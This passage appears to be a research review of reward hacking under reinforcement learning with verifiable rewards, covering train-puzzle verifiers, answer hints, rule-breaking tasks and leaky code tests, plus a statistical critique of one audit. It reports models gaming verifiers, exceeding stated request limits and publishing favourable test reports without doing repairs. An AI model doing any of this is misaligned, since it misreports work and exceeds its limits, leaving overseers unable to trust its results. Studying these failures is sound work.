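Some shortcuts leave a trace in the answer, so an experimenter can test for them without running the policy twice. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels each train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

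An ordinary verifier applies the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that the resulting labels are correct. It has to check the labels because the same rule can be written in many equivalent forms. But an answer that merely states "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" also produces the correct labels, so it earns the full reward without stating a rule.

To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues scored each one a second time on a renamed copy of the puzzle. In the copy, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, while colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list fails because no train there is called train0. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

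Both checks apply to the same answer, so the method needs no second sample, and chance variation between samples can't affect the result. It also works on commercial models whose internals are inaccessible. It shows that this particular answer depends on the names, which is a narrower finding than cue sensitivity.

Helff and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty. The table shows how many shortcut answers some of the models gave, and the percentage of the hardest 250 puzzles that each solved with a rule that also passed the renamed check.

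| Model | Shortcuts among 1,000 answers | Hardest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 23 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral-3 14B | 0 each | 1, 2 and 7 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLVR consistently take such shortcuts and that other models don't. The claim about other models fits their data, but "consistently" is too strong, because OLMo-3 7B, OLMo-3 32B and GPT-5 Mini at low effort count as RLVR models and took no shortcuts. The classification of OpenAI's models is an assumption, since the company doesn't publish its training methods in enough detail to confirm it.

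The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more informative because they had the same training setup, except that OLMo-3.1 had a longer RLVR phase. Only OLMo-3.1 listed cases. It did so in only 13 of 1,000 answers, but this suggests that the behavior can appear late in training.

Some of the lists are phrased as rules. One answer from GPT-5 stated that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to hide the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so the model phrased its list as one.

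### Training against the two verifiers

A comparison between finished models can't show that the verifier caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model, for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in whether the reward came from the ordinary check or the renamed one.

In the run with the ordinary check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale that goes up to 10. In the other run, the two scores stayed together throughout. Since only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the flaw in the ordinary check led the policy to exploit it, though there was only one run per verifier and one kind of puzzle.

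An experiment that finds no exploitation may have stopped too early. If Helff and colleagues had stopped at step 200, they would have seen two matching curves and no sign of exploitation.

These shortcuts exploit a flaw in the verifier, not an artifact in the data. The verifier wrongly accepts the list, and the renamed check fixes this without any change to the puzzles. A stricter verifier would not help with GooseReason-0.7M, where the rewarded letter is correct. The experiment shows that RLVR can reinforce an unintended route to the reward, but it doesn't show that a policy would find one that relies on a faint stylistic cue.

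The shortcuts were most common on difficult puzzles. For GPT-5 Mini at high effort, 59 of the 83 were in the hardest quarter. In *Spurious Tool Use*, by contrast, the shortcut formed only on the task that the policy had learned well. The two results are compatible because the shortcut accompanied behaviour that was earning reward in both cases. The policy in *Spurious Tool Use* earned reward by searching on factual questions, and a policy that can't find a puzzle's rule can still earn reward by giving a list.

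### Removing a hint from the prompt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted a much more valuable artifact. They trained small models on mathematics problems and numbered each problem with its correct answer, so a problem whose answer was 39 was number 39. The reward was accurate, so this is a data artifact in the strict sense. A policy could get each answer from the question number without doing any mathematics.

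They classify an answer as a shortcut if it is correct with the hint and the policy answers incorrectly without it. In a separate experiment, they biased the verifier to also accept any number divisible by 5. They then rescored the same answer with an unbiased verifier, much as Helff and colleagues did.

The policies learned to use the question numbers. They earned more reward than policies trained on clean data, but failed when the number was missing or misleading. Zhang and colleagues kept training until the reward exceeded that of the clean run, so the result shows that a policy can learn this shortcut but is little evidence of how readily it does so.

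In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a class has 93 students, of whom 70 take mathematics and 54 take a language, with everyone taking at least one. The problem asks how many take only mathematics. Without the hint, the trained policy correctly works out that 31 take both and that the answer is 70 − 31 = 39. It then changes its answer to 28, citing the options such problems typically have, although this one has none. Zhang and colleagues present this as a loss of genuine reasoning ability, but the policy can clearly still do the arithmetic and no longer relies on the result.

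(Another printed example, about an explicit hint, is no use as evidence. The output with the hint is about a collection of toy mascots, and the one without it is about overlapping rugs, so the two answer different questions.)

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to detect shortcuts when nobody knows what the hint is. They interrupted the policy's written reasoning after each step, forced it to answer, and measured how strongly it had already settled on an answer. Policies that used a shortcut tended to settle early. For one 3-billion-parameter model trained with the numbered problems, this measure separated shortcut answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.874. The method can flag suspicious answers, but a policy can also settle early because a problem is easy. It also doesn't work on a policy that answers with a single letter, because there is no written reasoning to interrupt.

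### Why one changed answer may be noise

The hint-removal test compares two random samples, which can differ even when the hint has no effect. Suppose a policy solves a problem 60% of the time with or without the hint. On average, 40% of its correct answers with the hint would be paired with a wrong answer without it, and would count as shortcuts by chance.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined problems that a Llama model had answered incorrectly without a hint and correctly with one. When the model retried these problems without the hint, it solved 59% of them, so its first failure had often been bad luck.

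A stricter test makes several attempts without the hint and counts the hinted answer as a shortcut only if all of them fail. In the example above, four attempts would reduce the false alarms from 40% of the correct hinted answers to about 2.6%. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* uses a stricter subset of this kind. However, the test excludes problems the policy sometimes solves unaided, including any on which a hint raises the success rate from 40% to 90%.

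For the average effect of a hint, there is no need to decide which individual answers are shortcuts. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a correct answer with the hint and $p_0$ the probability without it. If the two samples are independent, the rate of changes in one direction minus the rate in the other is

$$p_1(1-p_0) - p_0(1-p_1) = p_1 - p_0.$$

The random changes cancel, so the difference equals the cue sensitivity. In the example, 24% of pairs go from right to wrong when the hint is removed and 24% go from wrong to right, so the difference is correctly zero.

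Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a related baseline, the rate at which a model switches its answer when sampled again. Their training cues were meant to persuade a model of an answer, but sometimes the model moved away from it instead. This happened less often than the baseline rate, so Hase and Potts did not rewrite the model's reasoning in those cases. They also took the majority answer from three samples where models were especially uncertain.

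### Tasks built so that a violation pays more

In the experiments with planted cues, it is often unclear how much reward the shortcut adds. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which breaking a stated rule provably earns more reward than following it. In one family of tasks, an agent completes computing jobs and may make a limited number of requests to an external service. Requests beyond the limit still work, and the reward is based on the number of jobs completed, so the agent earns more reward by exceeding the limit.

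Every task meets two conditions. Some permitted way of working completes it, and the best permitted reward is lower than the best reward available by breaking the rule. If $\tau$ is a complete run of the task, $V(\tau)$ its reward and $C$ the set of runs that follow the rule, the second condition is

$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \notin C} V(\tau).$$

To confirm this without trying every possible run, Shen calculates an upper limit on what any permitted run could earn, then executes one violating run that earns more. If permitted runs can earn at most 0.7 and the violating run earns 0.9, the condition holds. The same limit serves as a strict test of the trained policy, since a violation counts as profitable only if its reward exceeds the limit.

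Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on such tasks. On a software task, the model committed profitable violations in 1 of 48 attempts before training and in all 48 afterwards. It learned to publish favourable test reports without making the repairs. Even on versions of the task with wider permissions, its score for repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208. On nine request-limit tasks, the untrained model committed no violations in 36 attempts, and the trained model committed 32. Choosing tasks for their lack of violations will exaggerate the increase somewhat, but it can't account for a rise of that size.

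Another test changed only the limit on requests, which was either low or high for the same jobs. Shen counted how often each policy made more requests than the low limit allowed. The table gives the percentages, from 48 attempts in each condition.

| Policy | Limit low (a violation) | Limit high (permitted) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.1 | 68.8 | 41.7 |
| Trained on the task reward | 75.0 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
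| Trained with a penalty for violations | 8.3 | 93.8 | 85.4 |

The last column is the same kind of measure as cue sensitivity, but here a policy should be sensitive. Training on the task reward made the policy use more requests everywhere and respond less to the limit. The penalty, which subtracted 1 from the reward of any run that broke the rule, made the policy respond much more to the limit. It worked less well on a policy that had already learned to break the rule. In a separate comparison of continued training on the request-limit tasks, the policy broke the rule in 34 of 48 attempts with the penalty and 44 without it.

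Shen also varied the share of training tasks that contained a conflict. After the same amount of training, a policy trained with conflicts in 25% of its tasks committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts at the request-limit tasks, compared with 81.3% for a policy trained only on conflicts. The lower rate was close to the untrained model's 12.5% in the paired test. But after 128 updates, a policy trained on the 25% mixture committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts.

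This makes the 80% threshold in *Spurious Tool Use* look less like a general rule. The two experiments diluted the shortcut in different ways. Putting the answer tags on mathematics problems made the cue misleading in some examples, so following it became less useful. Shen's ordinary tasks had a high limit, so a policy could make many requests and still earn reward. These tasks did not discourage the behaviour, and dilution only delayed it. To predict whether a minority of flawed items matters, an engineer would need to know whether the other items reward the same behaviour or discourage it.

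### What the positive results have in common

In all four sets of experiments, the shortcut was easy to follow and either was nearly always available or earned a lot of reward. The experimenters also knew what to look for, because they had planted the cue or identified the loophole. Each study leaves a different part of the case for exploitation unsettled.

| Study | What made the shortcut pay | What remains unproved |
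|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Tool Use* | A cue that marked questions where searching helps | Whether following the cue earned extra reward, and whether the result would repeat with other seeds |
| Helff and colleagues | A verifier that accepted lists | Whether policies exploit regularities in data when the verifier is sound |
| Zhang and colleagues | A question number that gave away the answer | How readily a policy finds the hint, since training continued until the reward overtook the clean run |
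| Shen | Rules that the task reward ignored | How much results vary between training runs, since each comparison used one trained policy per role |

None of the four experiments tested a weak stylistic difference that arose by accident. They show that RLVR can produce exploitation within tens or hundreds of steps when the shortcut is strong. A strong planted cue is therefore also a suitable positive control for an experiment on a weaker one.

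## An experiment that found a signal but no exploitation

In the second stage of the audit, Xin trained one policy on items from GooseReason-0.7M and another on paraphrased items, then compared how much each relied on the style of the options. The first policy should have relied on style more than the second if the original data had taught it a stylistic shortcut. Xin found no such difference. The first policy may have ignored the signal, but the experiment was too small to establish this, and its main measure may even get the direction of a difference wrong.

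### Two training sets and three versions of the test

Both policies started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Training adjusted only a small set of weights added to a compressed copy of the model, so it could run on a single 16 GB graphics card. Each policy trained for 60 GRPO steps, with two sampled answers per item and a reward for naming the correct letter.

One arm trained on the original items. For the control arm, the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct paraphrased every option, correct and incorrect, except code, which it only restyled. The options stayed in the same order, so the correct letter didn't change. Xin also gave each arm exactly 1,000 training items per domain, so that an effect of the amount of data couldn't be mistaken for an effect of its style.

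Both policies then answered the same 900 held-out items, 300 from each domain, in three versions. The original version is unmodified, and the neutralized version has every option paraphrased. The adversarial version is the neutralized one with one distractor restored to its original wording. For the item about ammonia and copper sulphate, the adversarial version would contain the paraphrased gold option, two paraphrased distractors and, say, the free-electron distractor exactly as GPT-5 wrote it.

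Xin expected a policy that relied on authentic-looking text to choose the restored distractor more often and lose accuracy. The exploitation gap measures that loss as accuracy on the neutralized items minus accuracy on the adversarial ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded accuracies. Guessing among the four options would give 25% accuracy.

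| Training data | Test items | Original | Neutralized | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All | 28.3 | 21.2 | 19.1 | 2.1 |
| Original | Code | 30.0 | 22.0 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| Original | Mathematics | 15.3 | 10.3 | 13.7 | −3.3 |
| Original | Science | 39.7 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Paraphrased | All | 29.9 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 2.7 |
| Paraphrased | Code | 33.0 | 26.3 | 20.7 | 5.7 |
| Paraphrased | Mathematics | 16.7 | 12.3 | 15.0 | −2.7 |
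| Paraphrased | Science | 40.0 | 31.3 | 26.3 | 5.0 |

The overall gap is 0.021 (19 of 900 items) for the policy trained on original data and 0.027 (24 of 900) for the control.

Xin concludes that training on the unmodified data did not measurably increase reliance on the shortcut, and lists several limits. The budget was far below production scale, each arm was run only once, and 300 items per domain are too few to measure very small effects precisely. The audit also covers only one corpus and one question format.

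According to Xin's text, the control arm's gap matches or exceeds the original-data arm's in code and science. In the table, this is true for code and mathematics, but in science the original-data arm's gap is larger by four items.

Both policies did slightly better on the adversarial mathematics items than on the neutralized ones, but each of these negative gaps is only about one standard error from zero. Xin attributes them to how the adversarial items came out in mathematics, reasoning that noise in a single run would be unlikely to appear in both policies. But both policies answered the same 300 items, so an unlucky sample would affect both in the same way.

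### Which option a learned cue would favour

The restored distractor is authentic only in that nobody had paraphrased it. GPT-5 wrote it and every other distractor in the corpus. In the original training data, GPT-5's style marks wrong answers, so a policy that had learned this cue might avoid the restored distractor.

Avoiding the restored distractor would raise accuracy. A policy that always rejected it and guessed among the other three options would get 33% of the adversarial items right and 25% of the neutralized ones, a gap of −8 points. Exploitation of this kind would make the gap smaller in the original-data arm than in the control arm, which is the pattern Xin observed and read as evidence against exploitation. The five-item difference is noise, but even a real difference in that direction would not rule out exploitation.

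The policy can't have learned to prefer unparaphrased text. Every option in the original training data was unparaphrased and every option in the control data was a paraphrase (or restyled code), so that property couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either arm.

Xin's prediction could still hold in some cases. For example, gold options might tend to contain more rare words than distractors, and the policy might have learned to favour rare words. If the small paraphrasing model replaced rare words with common ones, GPT-5's distractor could have more rare words than the paraphrased gold option, and the policy would favour the distractor. The direction of the effect depends on whether the paraphrases have more or less of the learned feature than GPT-5's text.

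Scoring the paraphrased gold options against the restored distractors with the first-stage classifiers could settle this for the five surface features, and could also show whether the paraphrasing worked. Xin describes the control corpus as free of the asymmetry but doesn't report an AUROC for it, and a paraphrase can retain traces of the original text. If the gold options were still recognizable in the control data, both policies would have had a cue to learn.

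A policy could show a positive gap without having learned anything about style. A 3-billion-parameter model will sometimes produce a clumsy paraphrase, and a fluent distractor from GPT-5 is more likely to be chosen than a garbled one. This would lower accuracy on the adversarial items in both arms, as happened in code and science. The control arm can correct for this only if fluency affects both policies in the same way.

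### Accuracy below guessing

On the neutralized items, the two policies scored 21.2% and 23.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The second score is within the range of chance, but the first is 2.6 standard errors too low. The mathematics score of 10.3% is much further from chance. Guessing on 300 items has a standard error of 2.5 points, so this score is almost six standard errors below 25%.

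Damaged paraphrases can't be the whole explanation. If a paraphrase removes the difference between right and wrong, accuracy should fall towards 25%, not below it. The policies also got only 15.3% and 16.7% of the original, unparaphrased mathematics items right.

Some of the answers may not have contained a letter that the scoring program could read, because the policies had only 16 tokens for each answer. "The correct option is C" fits, but an answer that begins by discussing the proof may be cut off before it gives a letter. If a policy guessed at random whenever it gave a letter, a score of 15.3% would mean that 39% of its answers had no readable letter, and a score of 10.3% would mean 59%.

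Truncated prompts are another possibility. Xin set the maximum prompt length to 384 tokens, while the default is 512 in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used GRPO trainer. A mathematics item contains a problem, a worked solution with a gap and four options that may each run to several steps, so many items could exceed 384 tokens. Paraphrases are often longer than the original text, so more of the neutralized items would exceed the limit.

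The effect of truncation depends on which end of the prompt is cut. In the format that Lu and colleagues used, the options come last. If the program cut the end, it would remove some options and any cues in them. If it cut the beginning, the policy would receive the options without most of the problem. Style would then be one of the few things left that could help, so the experiment would test for exploitation under unusually favourable conditions.

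The reported number of options could also be wrong. Xin reports four options per item, but Lu and colleagues favoured nine, and Xin doesn't describe how the extra distractors were dropped. Guessing among nine options gives 11%, close to the 10.3% and 12.3% in the neutralized mathematics column. If some items kept more than four options, the low scores would not be strange, but the comparison with 25% would be wrong.

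Finally, the policies may have processed the items correctly and still favored the wrong answers. GPT-5 was prompted to write plausible distractors, and a language model may assign a higher probability to GPT-5's wording than to the gold option's. The policy would then start with a preference against the gold style, and training on the original data would have to reverse that preference before any exploitation could appear.

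Most of these explanations should be easy to check with the code and data that Xin's paper links to. This would require counting the prompts over 384 tokens, the answers without a letter and the options per item, and tabulating how often each policy chose each letter. A policy that always answered B would score about 25% on all three versions and have an exploitation gap near zero, whatever its training data contained.

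Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that such details affect scores in ordinary evaluations. Reducing the maximum answer length lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, as did omitting the prompt template a model was trained with. They recommend a generous length limit and a robust way to extract answers.

The low mathematics scores also seem odd compared with the results of the three-option experiment by Lu and colleagues. Most items in that experiment were too easy for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a slightly smaller model than Qwen3-1.7B, yet Xin's policies scored below chance on four-option questions. The models aren't closely comparable, though, because ProRL-1.5B-v2 had far more reinforcement learning and could write out its reasoning.

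### No untrained baseline

Both policies scored about 7 points lower on the neutralized items than on the original ones. Xin describes the comparison as matched for difficulty, but the paraphrased items were clearly harder for these policies.

The loss could have come from damage to the items, truncation or a cue that both policies used. A shared cue is possible even though the control policy never trained on the original options, because Qwen3-1.7B could have preferred their style from the start. Xin doesn't report how the untrained model did on the three versions. If it also lost 7 points, training would not be the cause. If it lost none, training would have changed something in both arms, which would be surprising because only one had the artifact.

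Without that baseline, it is also unclear whether the policies learned anything. They scored about 40% on the original science items, well above chance, but the untrained model may have scored the same. Exploitation, as defined earlier, requires that training made the policy rely on the signal. A policy that hardly changed during training can't have learned to do this, so its exploitation gap would be uninformative.

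Even a rise in accuracy would need careful interpretation. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?*, some studies suggest that random or incorrect rewards can improve performance, mostly for the Qwen2.5 series on well-known mathematics benchmarks. The paper's explanation involves contamination, meaning that the benchmark problems were in the model's pretraining data. Qwen3 is a later series and GooseReason-0.7M is a different kind of test, so the same effect may not occur. Adding an arm with random rewards would show how much of any change came from the training procedure itself.

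### An effect of two points and a margin of five

Suppose that the probe does point the right way, and that the restored distractor attracts a policy that uses the cue. The next problem is whether 900 items are enough. If all the responses are independent, the variance of the difference between the two gaps is the sum of the variances of four accuracies:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{900}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(1-p_i),$$

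where the $p_i$ are 0.212, 0.191, 0.233 and 0.207. This gives a standard error of 0.027. The difference between the gaps is therefore −0.006 ± 0.053, a 95% interval from about −6 to +5 points.

The responses are not independent, because both policies answered the same items in each version. Items that are easy in one version tend to be easy in the other, which would narrow the interval. If a policy's answers to the two versions of an item had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink to about 3.8 points. Calculating the exact margin would require the individual answers.

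Assuming, as before, that the pooled AUROC also holds within items, a policy that relied only on a cue as weak as the one from the first stage would get about 31% of four-option items right, 6 points more than guessing. So the margin of error is nearly as large as the most the cue could add.

The exploitation gap would be even smaller than 6 points. A policy that picks whichever option looks most like a gold one gets 25% of neutralized items right, because all four options look alike. On an adversarial item in which one wrong option has the gold style, it picks that option 31% of the time. The remaining 69% is split evenly among the other three options, including the gold one, so its accuracy is 23%. The gap is only 2 points because two thirds of the choices that the cue attracts would otherwise have gone to the other wrong options.

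With a standard error of 0.027, the true difference between the gaps would have to be about 7.6 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Xin considers 900 items enough for the gap that the design targets, which is true for a strong shortcut. The experiment would probably have detected a policy that lost more than a third of its correct answers to the restored distractor, so it is reasonable evidence against an effect that severe. But it could not have distinguished a policy that fully used this weak cue from one that ignored it.

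Measuring how often each policy chose the restored distractor would have been more sensitive than measuring accuracy. For a policy that otherwise guesses, the cue changes that rate by 6 points and accuracy by 2. Because the number of items required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, this measure would require roughly a ninth as many items.

### How much training 60 steps provided

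The reported batch size of 8 could mean eight items or eight answers. Swift, a library for fine-tuning language models, counts GRPO batches in answers, according to its documentation. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* likewise calculates the number of distinct prompts by dividing the batch size by the number of answers per prompt. If Xin's software followed the same convention, each step covered four items and the whole run covered 240.

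That is 8% of the 3,000 items available to each arm. A policy with an accuracy between 25% and 30% gives one right and one wrong answer on about 40% of items, so roughly 100 pairs produced an update. In the earlier toy model, this number of pairs puts the cue about one and a half standard errors from zero, instead of the two calculated for eight items per step. About a third of the pairs would also have been code, where the first stage found little useful surface signal.

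Even someone who already suspected this cue would need about 430 items to have an 80% chance of confirming, at the usual 5% significance level, that following it gives the right answer 31% of the time rather than 25%. The policy trained on 240 items, and nothing in the reward indicated which of an option's many features was worth testing.

Xin's run involved less training than its number of steps implies. The policies in *Spurious Tool Use* trained for half as many steps but learned from about 15,000 answers, compared with 480 in Xin's run (or 960, if the batch size counts items).

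Unsloth also specifies more than two answers per prompt for GRPO. Two can work in principle, but a policy with 25% accuracy then gets no update from 62.5% of its items. With eight answers, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, that share falls to about 10%.

### Variation between training runs

Each arm was trained only once, so the difference between the gaps also includes random variation between training runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a related kind of variation by evaluating nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the answers. On two competition benchmarks with 30 and 40 problems, the standard deviation between evaluations ranged from 5 to 15 points, and they recommend at least ten seeds for tests of that size. When they re-evaluated OpenRS, a set of models with reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, they found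 no significant improvement.

Xin's test is much larger, and resampling the answers to 900 items should change accuracy by less than 1.5 points. On MATH500, a benchmark with 500 problems, most of the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested varied by less than 2 points. But Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated only the evaluation of each trained model. Repeating the training can change the model itself, for instance because the items come in a different order or the model samples different answers during training.

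The evidence on how much results vary between training seeds is mixed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model and half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs with identical settings differed by more than the effect of any tested change to the data or training recipe. All three models still always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and the length of their reasoning hardly varied.

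So we can't tell how much the exploitation gap would vary between runs of the same arm. If its standard deviation were 1 point, comparing one run with another would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points from this variation alone, which is more than the 2-point gap that a policy relying only on the cue would show. Five runs per arm would reduce the margin to about 1.2 points.

More runs don't remove the need for more items, as *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, notes about its own seed tests. Repeated runs on the same items can agree closely and still be misleading about other items, because the choice of items is the larger source of uncertainty. Xin's experiment has the opposite limitation, since an interval calculated from 900 items accounts for the choice of items but not the choice of seed.

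### An experiment that could support a negative result

A better experiment would need a probe that gives the wrong option the style gold options had in training, without changing its content. Most gold options in GooseReason-0.7M passed through another model before GPT-5 received them, so a test of human style should start from the original forum posts and textbooks.

For the ammonia item, the experimenter could use a textbook's description of how ammonia reacts with hydrochloric acid as the wrong option. The description is human-written and true, but it is the wrong answer here because the next equation in the solution needs hydroxide, which this reaction doesn't produce. GPT-5 would then reword the description to make a second version of the item, with everything else unchanged. A policy that prefers human style should choose the wrong option more often when it has the textbook's wording.

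Someone would have to check that the borrowed passage is wrong in its new place and stays wrong after rewording. This is easier than checking a paraphrased gold option, which has to remain exactly right. The control arm is still needed because rewording can change a passage's clarity. Longer passages of prose would make better probes than bare equations, which have little style.

Because Qwen3-1.7B is an open model, the experimenter can read the probability of each letter instead of sampling an answer. This avoids unreadable answers and most of the sampling noise. All the prompts should fit within the length limit.

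The comparison would need several arms:

| Arm | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | Shows how sensitive the model was to style before training |
| Human gold options, GPT-5 distractors | Contains the artifact under test |
| Gold options reworded by GPT-5, same distractors | Shows what training does when style no longer marks the answer |
| Human gold options with a planted cue | Shows that the experiment can detect exploitation |
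| Random rewards | Shows what changes without any useful reward |

The third arm changes only one option per item, so it is less likely to damage an item than paraphrasing all four. The experimenter should run the first-stage classifiers on the edited items, keeping each item's options on the same side of the train-test split, and proceed only if the AUROC has dropped to about 0.5.

The arm with the planted cue is the positive control. The experimenter adds a stock phrase such as "Note that" to one option in each item and decides how often that option is the gold one. If it always is, a working experiment should find exploitation quickly. If it is the gold option in 31% of items, the planted cue predicts the answer about as well as the real one. Testing several strengths in between would show how weak a cue can be before the experiment stops detecting its use. A negative result for the real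 cue could then be reported as finding no exploitation in a set-up that can detect the use of cues of at least a known strength.

For the test to be informative, the policy should also score well above chance on easier items of the same format, and its reward should rise during training. Otherwise, it may not be processing the options at all. The test should also include hard items, because a cue can raise the policy's reward most on items it can't solve. Results for easy and hard items should be reported separately.

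A null result also needs a margin, the largest effect that would still count as negligible, and the experimenter has to choose it before seeing the data. The result supports the absence of exploitation only if the whole range of plausible effects lies below the margin. Xin's range extends to about 5 points, so with a margin of, say, 1.5 points, the result would not support the absence of exploitation.

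A smaller margin requires more test items. If the policies sample their answers and the two arms are identical, about 1,300 items give an 80% chance of ruling out a 6-point difference in how often they choose the cued option. A margin of 1.5 points would require about 20,000. Using the probability each policy assigns to the cued option instead of sampled answers, and comparing the arms on the same items, would reduce these numbers. GooseReason-0.7M has far more than 20,000 items.

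Training should use larger batches and run for longer. With 64 items per step and eight answers per item, as in *Spurious Tool Use*, a policy at 25% accuracy would produce 1,800 mixed groups in a little over 30 steps, which should be enough to distinguish a cue of this strength from noise. With Xin's settings, producing the same number of mixed pairs would take about 1,200 steps if the batch size counts answers. Even after reaching 1,800, it would be better to continue training and test the policy at regular intervals, because the shortcut that Helff and colleagues found only became visible after about 250 steps.

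The four trained arms need 20 runs at five runs each, and 500 steps of that size would generate 256,000 answers per run. Each answer is only a letter long, but this is still far more than Xin could have done on one 16 GB card. The experimenter can limit the risk by starting with the positive control. If the policy doesn't learn to use a phrase that always marks the correct option, the set-up is faulty and the other runs would be wasted. If it learns to use that phrase but not one that marks the correct option 31% of the time, a negative result on the real cue would mean little, because the training is too short or the model too small.

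## Collecting reward through a flaw without learning to exploit it

A policy can earn undeserved reward from the first training step to the last without becoming more likely to do so. Suppose 10% of an untrained model's programs are wrong but pass a weak set of tests. If the figure is still 10% after training, the policy has collected a good deal of reward through the flaw but hasn't learned to exploit it. This is selection, in which errors that the model already made happen to earn reward. If the figure rises to 40%, while a control arm trained with sound tests stays at 10%, the policy has learned to exploit the tests.

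The reward log contains undeserved reward whether or not the policy has learned to exploit the flaw. Telling the two cases apart requires samples from the untrained model, measurements during training and a control arm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment with all three. The flaw it studies is a faulty verifier rather than an artifact in the data, but the question for both is whether training increased the behaviour that earns the undeserved reward.

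### The same tasks with weak and strong tests

MBPP is a collection of short Python tasks, most with about three tests each. MBPP+, a later project, added roughly a hundred tests per task. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of these tasks for 400 steps. The leaky arm rewarded passing the original tests, and the hardened arm rewarded passing the extra tests instead. Both arms had five runs and used the same tasks, random seeds and other settings. The experimenter then repeated the procedure with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

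A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. Such a program isn't always wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. In one task, the program must return the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. Because of a bug in the reference solution, the extra tests count 0 as the correct answer for "Aaa", when it should be 1. A review of all 2,821 false positives in the Qwen runs found that 47.6% were actually wrong programs. An earlier version of the review put the share at 68.8%, before the experimenter excused more cases like the "Aaa" one.

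The experimenter preregistered the main questions and thresholds, fixing them in writing before the relevant data existed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* labels the answers to those questions confirmatory and all other results, including the 47.6% figure, exploratory. Exploratory results deserve less trust because someone who tries many comparisons after seeing the data will find a few striking ones by chance.

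### Predicting where the reward will leak

Before training, the experimenter sampled 16 programs per task from the model and ran both sets of tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of its programs that fail the extra tests, out of those that pass the original tests. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

This audit predicted well where undeserved reward would occur. The experimenter ranked the tasks by leakiness and by the share of programs rewarded during training that were false positives. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.80, and 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On the 77 training tasks the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. These results are confirmatory, and those for the other two models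 were similar, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

Unlike Xin's classifiers, which examined only the data, this audit examines what the model writes, so it detects a flaw only if the model already triggers it. That probably explains much of the audit's success, but it also means the audit can miss flaws that the model triggers rarely. Programs sampled during training revealed false positives on 74 tasks that the audit had passed as clean.

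### What a non-inferiority margin rules out

The leaky arm earned 8.37 percentage points more reward in training than the hardened arm. False positives account for nearly all of this, since the 2,821 make up about 8.8% of the roughly 32,000 programs sampled in the five leaky runs. (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* calls this a share of the rewarded programs, but its other counts fit only a share of all programs.)

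To check whether the weak tests had also made the policy less capable, the experimenter gave both arms 128 unseen MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from HumanEval+, another set of Python problems, and scored their solutions with extra tests. The hardened arm scored 0.20 points higher.

The experimenter judged this gap with a non-inferiority test, which is passed if the data rule out a loss larger than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 1.5 points and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75, so the leaky arm passed.

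But a margin of 1.5 points is generous here, because training raised the pass rate by only about 2 points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+). A loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of that gain, and a loss of 0.75 points roughly a third of it. For the Llama model, the bound on the MBPP tasks alone was also above the margin. The confirmatory result therefore rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but the weak tests could still have reduced the gain from these short runs by a fair amount.

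### The case for selection

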